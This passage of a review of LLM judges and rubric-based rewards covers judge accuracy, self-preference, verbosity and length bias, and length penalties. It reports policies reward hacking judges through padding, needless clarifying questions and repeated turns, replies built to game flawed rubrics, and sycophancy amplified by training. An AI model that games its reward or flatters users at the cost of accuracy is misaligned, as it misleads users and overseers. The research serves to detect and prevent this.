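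*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a fairer comparison. Three senior physicians independently grade the same 159 replies. Each physician's grades are compared with the shared verdict of the other two, and a fourth physician decides where those two disagree. The judge passes if its macro F1 is at least the lower quartile of the three physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. The second condition is easier to meet with a smaller test because the interval is wider.

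Training uses the score for a whole reply, and judges with the same accuracy on single criteria can differ in how far off that score is. In the Japanese test, Qwen3.8-27B's scores for whole replies were off by 0.144 on average, Claude Opus 5.5's by 0.187 and GPT-6.1-Sol's by 0.261. Wrong verdicts distort the score more when they fall on heavily weighted criteria or all err in the same direction.

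Two other benchmarks test single verdicts outside medicine. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, which has 2,458 human-labelled verdicts on long research reports and coding sessions. RubricEval, from Pan and colleagues, has 3,486 verdicts on whether replies followed instructions, including in multi-turn conversations. Its hard part consists of verdicts on which a panel of four models kept disagreeing. The scores below are balanced accuracy, so guessing would score 50.

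| Test | Best judge | Score | Human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuVerBench, research reports | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| RuVerBench, coding sessions | GPT-5.4 | 89.4 | 90.5 |
| RubricEval, easy part | Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | – |
| RubricEval, hard part | o3 | 84.8 | – |

RuVerBench shows that the best judges can match trained people on well-specified criteria, even in documents of several thousand words. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check, so judges in ordinary use face a harder task. In one example, the criterion was that the assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant rightly refused to reveal a password but told the user about the confidential rule that forbade it. The judge wrongly passed the reply because the password stayed secret.

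GPT-4o scored 84.4 on the easy part of RubricEval but only 56.0 on the hard part, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7. Both hard-part scores are little better than guessing. The top score of 84.8 needs some caution because o3 was one of two models that settled the labels for the hard part. People who checked a sample from both parts agreed with the labels 85% of the time, so wrong labels may account for many of the points lost by a judge scoring in the mid-80s.

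Agreement can be much lower for the qualities that matter most in conversation. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether chat models encourage users to become attached to them, and uses Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 to score every turn. The rank correlation between the two judges was below 0.6 for five of the six main signals. It was 0.49 for endorsing the chatbot as a substitute for other people and 0.48 for joining in a cycle of repeated reassurance.

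*CoMPASS* attributes the low correlations to a lack of variation in the replies. When a model's replies all receive similar scores, small differences between the judges can change the ranking of the replies. Replies in a GRPO group are often similar too. A judge that ranks different chatbots reliably may be much less reliable within such a group, so a developer should also validate it on groups of replies from the policy.

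### Repeated calls and stated reasons

Stability is the easiest property to check because the test needs no experts. The developer sends the same reply and criterion to the judge several times and counts how often the verdict changes. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs. When Hisada and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B grade the same replies twice on unchanged criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts differed. At that rate, if changes are independent across criteria, more than half of replies with ten criteria would have at least one verdict change on a second grading.

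*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tests how often the judge's verdict stays the same when its instructions tell it to be strict, neutral or lenient. Neither form of stability guarantees accuracy, since a judge that always outputs "no" is perfectly stable.

A judge can also reach a correct verdict for bad reasons. In a pairwise comparison, guessing gives the right answer half the time, so training a judge only on whether it picked the right reply can reinforce a faulty explanation that preceded a lucky choice. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses critiques written by people to check which points a judge's explanation covers and whether it is correct about them.

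Studies disagree on whether writing out reasons makes a judge's verdicts more accurate. Pan and colleagues found that it did, but in the Japanese medical test, both models tried with and without extended reasoning did slightly better without it. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that giving the verdict before the explanation was the most accurate order in five of eight settings. A developer therefore has to test the exact prompt and settings the training run will use.

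### Preference for the judge's own family

A judge may be too generous to replies from its own model family. High marks alone don't prove this, because the replies may be good. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, look only at criteria that a reply fails. They divide the judge's false-positive rate on its own replies by its average false-positive rate on replies from unrelated models:

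self-preference ratio = FPR(own replies) / FPR(unrelated models' replies)

A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. Pombal and colleagues used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a unit test for code, so they knew for certain which replies failed. Even with these objective criteria, the judges were not always impartial. On the code tests, most judges had ratios between 1 and 2, but GPT-5's was 20, although about 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. On the instruction-following tests, 11 of 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two.

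HealthBench has no program to check answers against its criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges as the reference. GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points too high out of 100, and the largest distortion for any model was 10 points. Some judges were harder on their own answers, including Llama 4 Maverick, with a ratio of 0.71. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy, and it was also stronger on criteria that describe faults. On the instruction-following tests, a majority vote of judges from five families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

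Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight anonymous answers to each question. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 200 simulated consultations, the gap was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, with no clear change as the conversations grew from two turns to eight.

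Counting how often a judge prefers its own answers would have been a misleading measure of bias, because the count also depends on how good the answers are. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked them first overall. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own above only 18.8%, yet it still placed these weak answers higher than the other judges did. Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the judges with physicians, so the study shows how much the judges disagree with one another but not how accurate each one is.

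Other checks found little or no self-preference. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), three judges rescored 200 outputs, and none favoured its own family by more than 1.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, reports no strong pattern of self-preference except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. The judging format may explain part of the difference. Ansari and colleagues used rankings, and Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared replies directly than when they graded them separately.

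If a judge gave the same bonus to every reply from its own model family, the bonus would cancel within a GRPO group. But Ansari and colleagues found that naming the model behind each answer slightly reduced self-preference, which suggests that judges respond more to a familiar style than to a name. Some replies in a group will have more of that style than others, so training could push the policy towards the judge's own way of writing, although neither study tested this by training a policy.

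### Faults in the rubric itself

A judge that applies a rubric perfectly will also apply the rubric's mistakes. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected came from HealthBench's original rubrics. One criterion deducted eight points for correct first-aid instructions. Elsewhere, one criterion awarded seven points for advising the user to stop a medicine, and another deducted ten for the same advice.

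A rubric written for one country can also be wrong in another. When a user in the Japanese version reported chest pain, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly said to call 119 for an ambulance. The reply scored 0.51 under a directly translated rubric, which still required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 under the adapted rubric. Comparing the judge's verdicts with experts' would miss this fault, since an expert applying the translated criterion as written would also mark it "not met".

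Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, test for a different fault by using questions that have no valid answer. Each of their 169 tasks provides a few documents and presses for a firm conclusion that the documents cannot support, perhaps because the evidence is missing or the sources conflict. A certificate for each task states what an honest reply must acknowledge and which claims it must not make. The test has four steps:

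1. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents, without seeing the certificate.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes a reply designed to score as high as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this reply and an honest one against the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the designed reply against the certificate.

The rubric has failed if the designed reply violates the certificate but scores at least as high as the honest one.

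One task requires a single percentage for the chance that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and very uncertain evidence on hospital patients. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave 15 points for a single number, 15 for showing no doubt, and 20 for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. The designed reply, which gave a probability of 0.0%, scored 100, while the honest reply, which stated that the documents supported no such figure, scored 36.

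On the 150 tasks that all eleven rubric writers attempted, the rubrics' failure rates ranged from 8% (Claude Opus 5) to 26% (GPT-5.4-mini). On 45 tasks chosen because at least two of three earlier writers had failed on them, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the certificates never failed on those 45. This was expected, since they contained the rules used to check the replies, but it shows that a suitable rubric was possible. A crude rubric that only rewarded a decisive answer failed 64% of the time, less often than the rubrics from seven of the eleven models.

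Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and only before correcting for the three comparisons. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, 27 tasks had some rubrics that failed and some that held, so checking one rubric from a model reveals little about whether its next one will hold.

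The failure rate depends a lot on which model checks the replies. For one set of 45 rubrics and designed replies, it was 33% with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment is therefore good evidence that capable models write exploitable rubrics, but not of how often they do. The tasks concern claims about documents, but similar problems arise in conversation. For example, a user who demands a yes or no on whether an estranged partner will come back is also asking for something an honest reply cannot give.

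### Replies the judge has not yet seen

Good results in these tests don't guarantee a good policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues also trained small policies on medical and scientific questions, using the kinds of verdict they had tested. Measured against the majority view of three stronger models, GPT-OSS-20B's scores from 0 to 10 were less accurate than its yes/no verdicts in all four settings. Yet the policies trained on those scores did better in seven of eight comparisons. One likely reason is that the finer scores produced fewer ties.

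A more basic limitation is that all these tests use replies written before training. *ImpossibleRubrics* comes closest to overcoming this because its replies are designed to target the rubric, but each reply is a single attempt. During training, a policy makes thousands of attempts and learns from the judge's score on each one.

Suppose all 90 wrongly credited replies in the warning-signs example contain the sentence "See a doctor if you are worried", which the judge mistakes for a list of warning signs. Training will make that sentence more common. If the policy comes to write it in every reply and never names a warning sign, the judge's false-positive rate on the policy's replies will rise from 10% to 100%. The judge would still be right on 90.5% of the original 1,000 replies.

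## Rewarding length, fluency and confident style

A policy can add length, tidy formatting and a confident tone to almost any reply, so a judge that favours these features gives the policy a small bonus on nearly every prompt. By contrast, a stock sentence about seeing a doctor can earn undeserved credit only on criteria about warning signs. Length, formatting and confidence also accompany real quality fairly often, so it is hard to stop rewarding them without making the reward less accurate.

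### When a longer reply is a better reply

Verbosity bias is a judge's preference for longer replies whose extra text adds nothing. If the longer of two replies about chest pain names warning signs that the shorter one omits, the judge should prefer it. A test of verbosity bias therefore has to control what the extra text contains.

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measure how much longer chatbots' answers to simple requests are than the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. "You're welcome" is enough for a thank-you, and one word for a question about the capital of Australia. Across 76 chat models, the median excess length on 304 such prompts varied by a factor of about ten. But most conversation has no agreed minimum, and a man describing a quarrel with his brother, for example, might want a reply of two sentences or ten.

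Headings and bullet points can help someone follow instructions, so a judge's preference for them is a bias only where it exceeds human readers' preference for them in the same content. For confident tone, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an unhedged correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then an unhedged wrong one.

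### How judges differ

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) compared five judges from four developers. (Liu and colleagues wrote a different study with the same main title.) For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an answer, then expanded it without adding facts. The answers averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. Each judge read both and chose one or declared a tie. The verbosity score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. With no ties, a score of +0.44 means the judge chose the longer answer 36 times and the shorter one 14 times.

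Another 25 pairs each contained a complete answer and a copy cut to about 40% of its length. In these pairs, the longer answer is the better one. A third set paired plain prose with the same content in Markdown, using headings, bullets and bold type. Its score works like the verbosity score, and positive numbers indicate a preference for Markdown.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Chose the complete answer over the cut one | Preference for Markdown |
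|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

A judge that always picked the longer answer would also do well on the cut answers, so the first two columns have to be read together. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o favoured complete answers without favouring padding, while the other three favoured both. With only 50 pairs, Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, which chance could easily produce, so it is weak evidence that Claude prefers shorter answers. The gap between Claude and Llama is too large to put down to chance. The test material is also imperfect, because some of the "expansions" came out shorter than the originals. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, so the longer answer in those pairs was the original,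 not the padded one.

The scores depend on the judge's instructions as well as the model. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step, GPT-4o's verbosity score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. The same instruction reduced Claude's preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49. No tested prompt reduced verbosity bias in every judge.

Two people, including Soumik, also read 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so their choices were close to chance. On the same pairs, four of the judges chose Markdown 73–97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. The judges' preference for Markdown was strongest for maths and factual questions and weakest for creative writing, where Claude had none. Emotional conversations are probably closer to creative writing than to maths, but the study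 did not include any.

All five of these judges date from 2025 or earlier. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested two newer judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Within a question, longer answers earned higher marks, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, but models that wrote longer answers did not earn higher marks than other models. This suggests that the correlation reflects content rather than verbosity bias, since a longer answer to a given question tends to cover more of the marking scheme.

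Lin's judges had a marking scheme, usually with an official answer. On half of the questions, Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer, and the marks hardly changed. When Lin removed the official answer too, marks rose by 7% of the maximum, and a measure of agreement between judges fell from 0.89 to 0.63. A chat judge usually has no official answer, so the absence of length bias in exam marking may not extend to conversation.

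### Reward models that penalise length

In a study published in March 2026, Fein and colleagues tested reward models rather than judges that follow written instructions. For each school maths problem, they collected a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). They then counted how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

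| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats wrong one | Padded correct answer beats wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually picked the correct answer when padding made that answer longer. The four newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. A developer who tested only for a preference for long answers would have missed this bias.

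All five reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, they outscored wrong answers less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On multiple-choice maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B, then at the top of a leading reward-model benchmark, scored a hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time. In real conversation, such a reward would favour a confident wrong diagnosis over a tentative correct one.

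*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type among other surface features that can affect the score. A reward model may also respond to how typical a text is of a particular language model's writing. Fein and colleagues measured this typicality by comparison with the writing of nine other models. Its correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1, but for some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative.

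### What the bias does in training

Reward was linked to length before rubric judges came into use. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, cites a 2024 study which found that much of the improvement in reward from human-preference training came from longer replies. The review also cites evidence that the training algorithm GRPO, and not only the judge, can lengthen replies, especially wrong ones. The original version of GRPO averages the update over the tokens of each reply, so a long wrong reply is penalized less per token than a short one.

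In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on a mixture of maths, coding, translation and chat, with GPT-5 scoring the outputs. Average output length grew by 33% in the first model and 37% in the second. Some of the added text may have been useful, since both models became more accurate on school maths problems. But the first model got worse on harder maths and on one of two coding tests. Its chat score rose from 69.0 to 71.3, but GPT-5 also judged the chat test, so the gain could reflect better replies or just longer ones.

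In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. The model wrote 16 candidate lines at a time, and another copy of the same model judged each one against the line in the original dialogue. The judge gave each candidate up to 2 points, based on how similar its meaning was to the original line's and whether it contained all the information in that line.

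The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 for a policy that answered directly and 1.8 for one that first wrote out its reasoning. Over the same period, both policies became worse at predicting what real people said. The average log-probability they gave to the real line (closer to zero is better) fell from −3.6 to −4.4 without reasoning and to −10.2 with it. Two annotators compared 100 generated lines from each model with the real ones. They chose the untrained model's line 36.5% of the time, chose the line from a model trained directly on the human dialogues 47% of the time, and never chose a line from either judge-trained policy.

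Gandhi and colleagues describe several exploits:

- very long replies
- needless reaffirmation of what the other person had said
- superfluous clarifying questions
- several alternative lines in parentheses
- word-for-word repetition of recent turns

Most of these are plausible ways to satisfy a completeness criterion. A reply that offers three alternatives is more likely to include the right one, and neither criterion penalized saying too much. The researchers had considered scoring style as well, but left it out because even Claude Opus 4.5's style scores had a correlation of only 0.35 with people's.

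They filtered out some of the simpler exploits and added a length term to the reward, but the policy learned others. All the exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. This suggests that stronger judges may be harder to exploit, but the study gives no figures for the difference, and the policy was trained only against the small judge. A policy trained against Opus might have learned exploits that work on Opus. The task also differs from ordinary chat, where an assistant often has good reason to say more than a friend would.

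Training with a rubric doesn't always lengthen replies. Mahmoud and colleagues saw replies grow from 2,086 to 5,778 characters as the policy met more criteria that require something to be present. But in *Health-SCORE* (2026), final answers to health questions shrank from 683 tokens to 364 under one set of rubrics, and to 425 under rubrics written by people.

### Correcting scores for length

Evaluators often correct for length after the judging is done. To calculate a length-controlled win rate, they fit a statistical model that predicts the judge's choices from the difference in length and from which chatbot wrote each reply. In simplified form:

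P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + b·d))

Here d is the difference in length, b is how strongly the judge responds to length, and q covers everything else. The corrected win rate is the win rate predicted when d = 0. If q is 0.2 and A's longer replies add 0.6, A wins 69% of comparisons before the correction and 55% after it.

Borisov and colleagues report that this correction brought an automatic ranking of chatbots closer to one based on human votes. But the correction does not distinguish padding from completeness. They also describe research that attributes most of the advantage of longer replies to the extra information they contain. If that is right, the correction removes some deserved credit. An alternative is to compare each reply with a reference of similar length.

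Sometimes the correction makes no difference. In *NoeVera* (2026), which evaluates AI research assistants, adjusting rubric scores to a common length of 1,240 words changed them by less than 0.01 and left every ranking the same. In medicine it can matter a great deal. HealthBench Professional, a newer version of HealthBench, subtracts a fixed amount for each character beyond 2,000 and adds the same amount for each character below. According to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the formula is:

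adjusted score = score − c(length − 2,000)

With c = 0.0000294, an extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by 2.9 points out of 100. The report uses a larger c for the HealthBench Hard questions, where an extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by 7.8 points. On those questions, KMed-31B scored 25.3 after adjustment and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.2. Their answers averaged about 4,100 and 1,700 characters respectively, which implies unadjusted scores of roughly 42 and 39, so the penalty reversed their order.

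The size of a length penalty is hard to justify because length and content change together. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* estimates the effect of length by asking two models for concise, normal and detailed answers. Asking for detail also changes the content of an answer, so the benchmark uses its length-adjusted scores only as a check on the main results.

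Developers also shorten answers in response to a known length penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose answers to HealthBench Professional averaged a rubric score of 0.47 when under 2,000 characters, 0.68 at 2,000–3,000 and 0.71 at 4,000–5,000. Its developers told it to aim for 2,000–3,000 characters, which cut the average length from 4,383 characters to 2,789 and the penalty by 4.7 points.

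In reinforcement learning, the length penalty goes into the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that output length stayed stable with the penalty in a rubric-based reward, but grew without limit when the researchers removed it.

Because GRPO magnifies small reward differences within a group, even a tiny length penalty can have a large effect. Suppose a judge gives the same score to four replies of 180, 200, 200 and 220 tokens. Without a penalty, all four advantages are zero. With a per-token penalty, they become +1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22, almost regardless of how small the penalty is, so a group with tied scores trains the policy only to write shorter replies.

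### When a length penalty moves the bias elsewhere

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting one bias can make a policy exploit another. Features such as length, confidence and agreement with the user are correlated, and each is some evidence of quality. Removing one from the reward still lets the policy exploit the others, and may also remove a constraint on them.

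Suppose a caveat makes a reply 20 tokens longer and makes it sound less sure. A biased reward model adds 0.5 for the extra length and subtracts 0.4 for the lost confidence, so the caveat raises the score by 0.1 and the policy keeps it. If a developer removes the length bonus, the caveat lowers the score by 0.4 and the policy learns to leave it out. The policy becomes more confident even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

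Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty by training Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO, using the same Skywork-Llama-8B reward model that had heavily penalised hedged answers. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and ran each version four times. At the highest setting, a 20-token caveat lowers the score by 1.6 points, in addition to any deduction the reward model makes for doubt.

| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
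|---|---|---|
| Average reply length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Trivia accuracy fell by 15 points, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The length penalty caused the decline, since training without it left trivia accuracy and stated confidence at their starting levels. It is less certain whether accuracy fell because training rewarded confidence. Stated confidence rose only slightly, and the pressure to be brief may have harmed the answers directly. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success.

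Developers commonly check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of replies. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the true quality of every reply in the set is known. Their proof constructs four cases with the same test replies, reward and correction but different starting policies. Training leads to different outcomes in the four cases, but the test scores are identical because the test set does not contain the replies that each policy will learn to write.

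To tell the outcomes apart, a developer has to train one policy with the correction and one without, then compare their replies for true quality and for other unwanted features:

| Change in true quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Improvement with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Bias has moved, without net harm |
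| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias has moved and does harm |

This works only for features the developer thinks to measure, and true quality is hard to measure in conversation. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, using two or more starting policies. None of the 30 published correction methods they reviewed had enough evidence to show success in this sense. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting, and for thirteen of the others, no one measured the true quality of the resulting policy's replies.

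One of the five methods removes the overall relationship between reward and length across many prompts. In a new test, it reduced the average correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy learns from comparisons between replies to the same prompt. In those comparisons, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter replies after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than they'd had before in either direction. When the researchers used one corrected reward model to pick the best of many answers to maths problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

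The evidence that a length penalty could increase sycophancy is indirect. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people on a Reddit forum who had asked whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged these people to be at fault. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. A length penalty would therefore slightly favour telling people they had done nothing wrong. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on the measure of sycophancy.

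## Rewarding warmth and agreement

Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment, is easy to confuse with warmth. Suppose a woman writes that her father has died of cancer and that she blames herself, because she once gave him a microwave oven. Two replies are equally tender:

- "I'm so sorry about your father. It's natural to look for a reason after a loss like this, but microwave ovens don't cause cancer. Your present didn't make him ill."
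- "I'm so sorry about your father. Please don't be hard on yourself. You couldn't have known what the microwave would do."

The second reply assumes, without saying so, that microwave ovens cause cancer, and it leaves her feeling guilty about something she didn't do. A judge that scores only empathy could give both replies full marks. A rule against opening compliments, like Kimi K2's, would not help, because neither reply opens with a compliment.

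In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions for calling a reply sycophantic. The user must have given a cue, such as a belief or a self-image. The reply must move towards that cue, and the move must make the reply less truthful, critical or complete. Both replies to the grieving woman respond to the same cue, but only the second moves towards it. Under this rule, empathy alone is never sycophantic, but a reply can be sycophantic even if every sentence in it is true. So far, Li and colleagues have tried the rule on only 48 annotated items.

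A model that changes its answer when a user objects may also have been unsure of that answer. For *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times to see how consistently they answered, then suggested another wrong option. On economics questions, the models switched to it 10% of the time when their earlier answers were all the same, and 38% of the time when they varied. Guo and colleagues count a switch as sycophancy only when the earlier answers were consistent. But leaving out the uncertain cases lowers the average switching rate by only two or three percentage points, so uncertainty explains little of the total.

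### What warmth costs in accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendlier style makes a model less accurate. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in warmer language, instructing it to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o to imitate the rewritten replies.

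Each model answered the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine before and after this training. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training added 4.9 percentage points to the error rate on general knowledge, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. The average increase was 7.43 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

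The gap between the warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last figure comes from a separate analysis, in which the gap on plain questions was 6.8 points. Warm models were therefore most likely to give worse answers to users who were sad or held false beliefs.

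Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only to 6.99 points. The team also trained three of the models in the same way on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the effect. Merely instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

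This training was supervised, and no judge supplied a reward. The experiment therefore shows that training for warmth can make a model less accurate, but it does not show a fault in judges. It is still relevant to judges because a reward for empathy, like those used to train emotional-support models, pushes a policy towards the same kind of language. However, the training did not penalise errors, whereas a judge's rubric can include a criterion for accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together but did not test this. They also compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. If GPT-4o softened some corrections in the rest, the models may have learned to do so directly from their examples.

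### How training amplifies agreement

Reinforcement learning adds a further mechanism, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They start with a model that has not yet trained on a reward and a user who holds a false belief. Some of the model's possible replies agree with the belief, and the others correct it. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The share of agreeing replies changes as follows:

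new share − p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀

Here p is the original share of agreeing replies, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(βr) among agreeing and correcting replies. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose the model agrees in 30% of its replies, and every agreeing reply receives a reward 0.5 higher than every correcting one. The share of agreeing replies then rises to 41% with β at 1, 54% with β at 2 and 76% with β at 4. If the model had initially agreed in only 1% of its replies, the share would still be just 7% with β at 4. A model that rarely agrees with a particular false belief is thus fairly well protected against a reward that favours agreement.

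When training is weak, only the average rewards matter. Strong training gives more influence to rare replies with very high rewards, which can change which kind of reply becomes more common. Suppose all correcting replies earn 1, while 95% of agreeing replies earn 0 and the other 5% earn 4. The agreeing replies average only 0.2, and training makes them less common when β is 0.1 but more common when β is 1. A judge that usually marks agreement down could therefore still encourage it by giving very high scores to a few especially touching replies. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for a system that writes several replies and shows the user only the one with the highest score.

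These results apply to any fixed reward, including a judge's score, although real training only approximates the ideal case. Two further theorems concern reward models. Such a model gives agreeing replies a higher average reward than correcting ones when labellers' average log-odds of choosing the agreeing reply over the correcting one are positive. This average can be negative even when labellers prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if they choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the average is slightly negative, and the reward model will favour correction on average. The first of these theorems assumes that the reward model can reproduce the labellers' preferences exactly. The second allows for some error, provided that the average log-odds are large enough to outweigh it.

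Labellers might choose an agreeing reply because it seems more supportive or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also picks the reply, since that person is more likely to hold the misconception.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief:

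λ = max{0, (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)}

In the example with a fixed bonus for agreement, the penalty is 0.5, equal to the bonus, and the share of agreeing replies stays at 30%. Of all the policies that prevent sycophancy from increasing, this penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary training. It does not reduce the sycophancy already present. Applying it also requires a way to identify false beliefs and detect agreement, even when implied, as in the microwave example. A policy might learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with the penalty.

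In one test of how often public reward models favour agreement, a model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each factual question with a false belief added. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring reply from more candidates led to more agreement with the false belief, as the theory predicts, while on the rest it led to less.

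### When sycophancy appears in training

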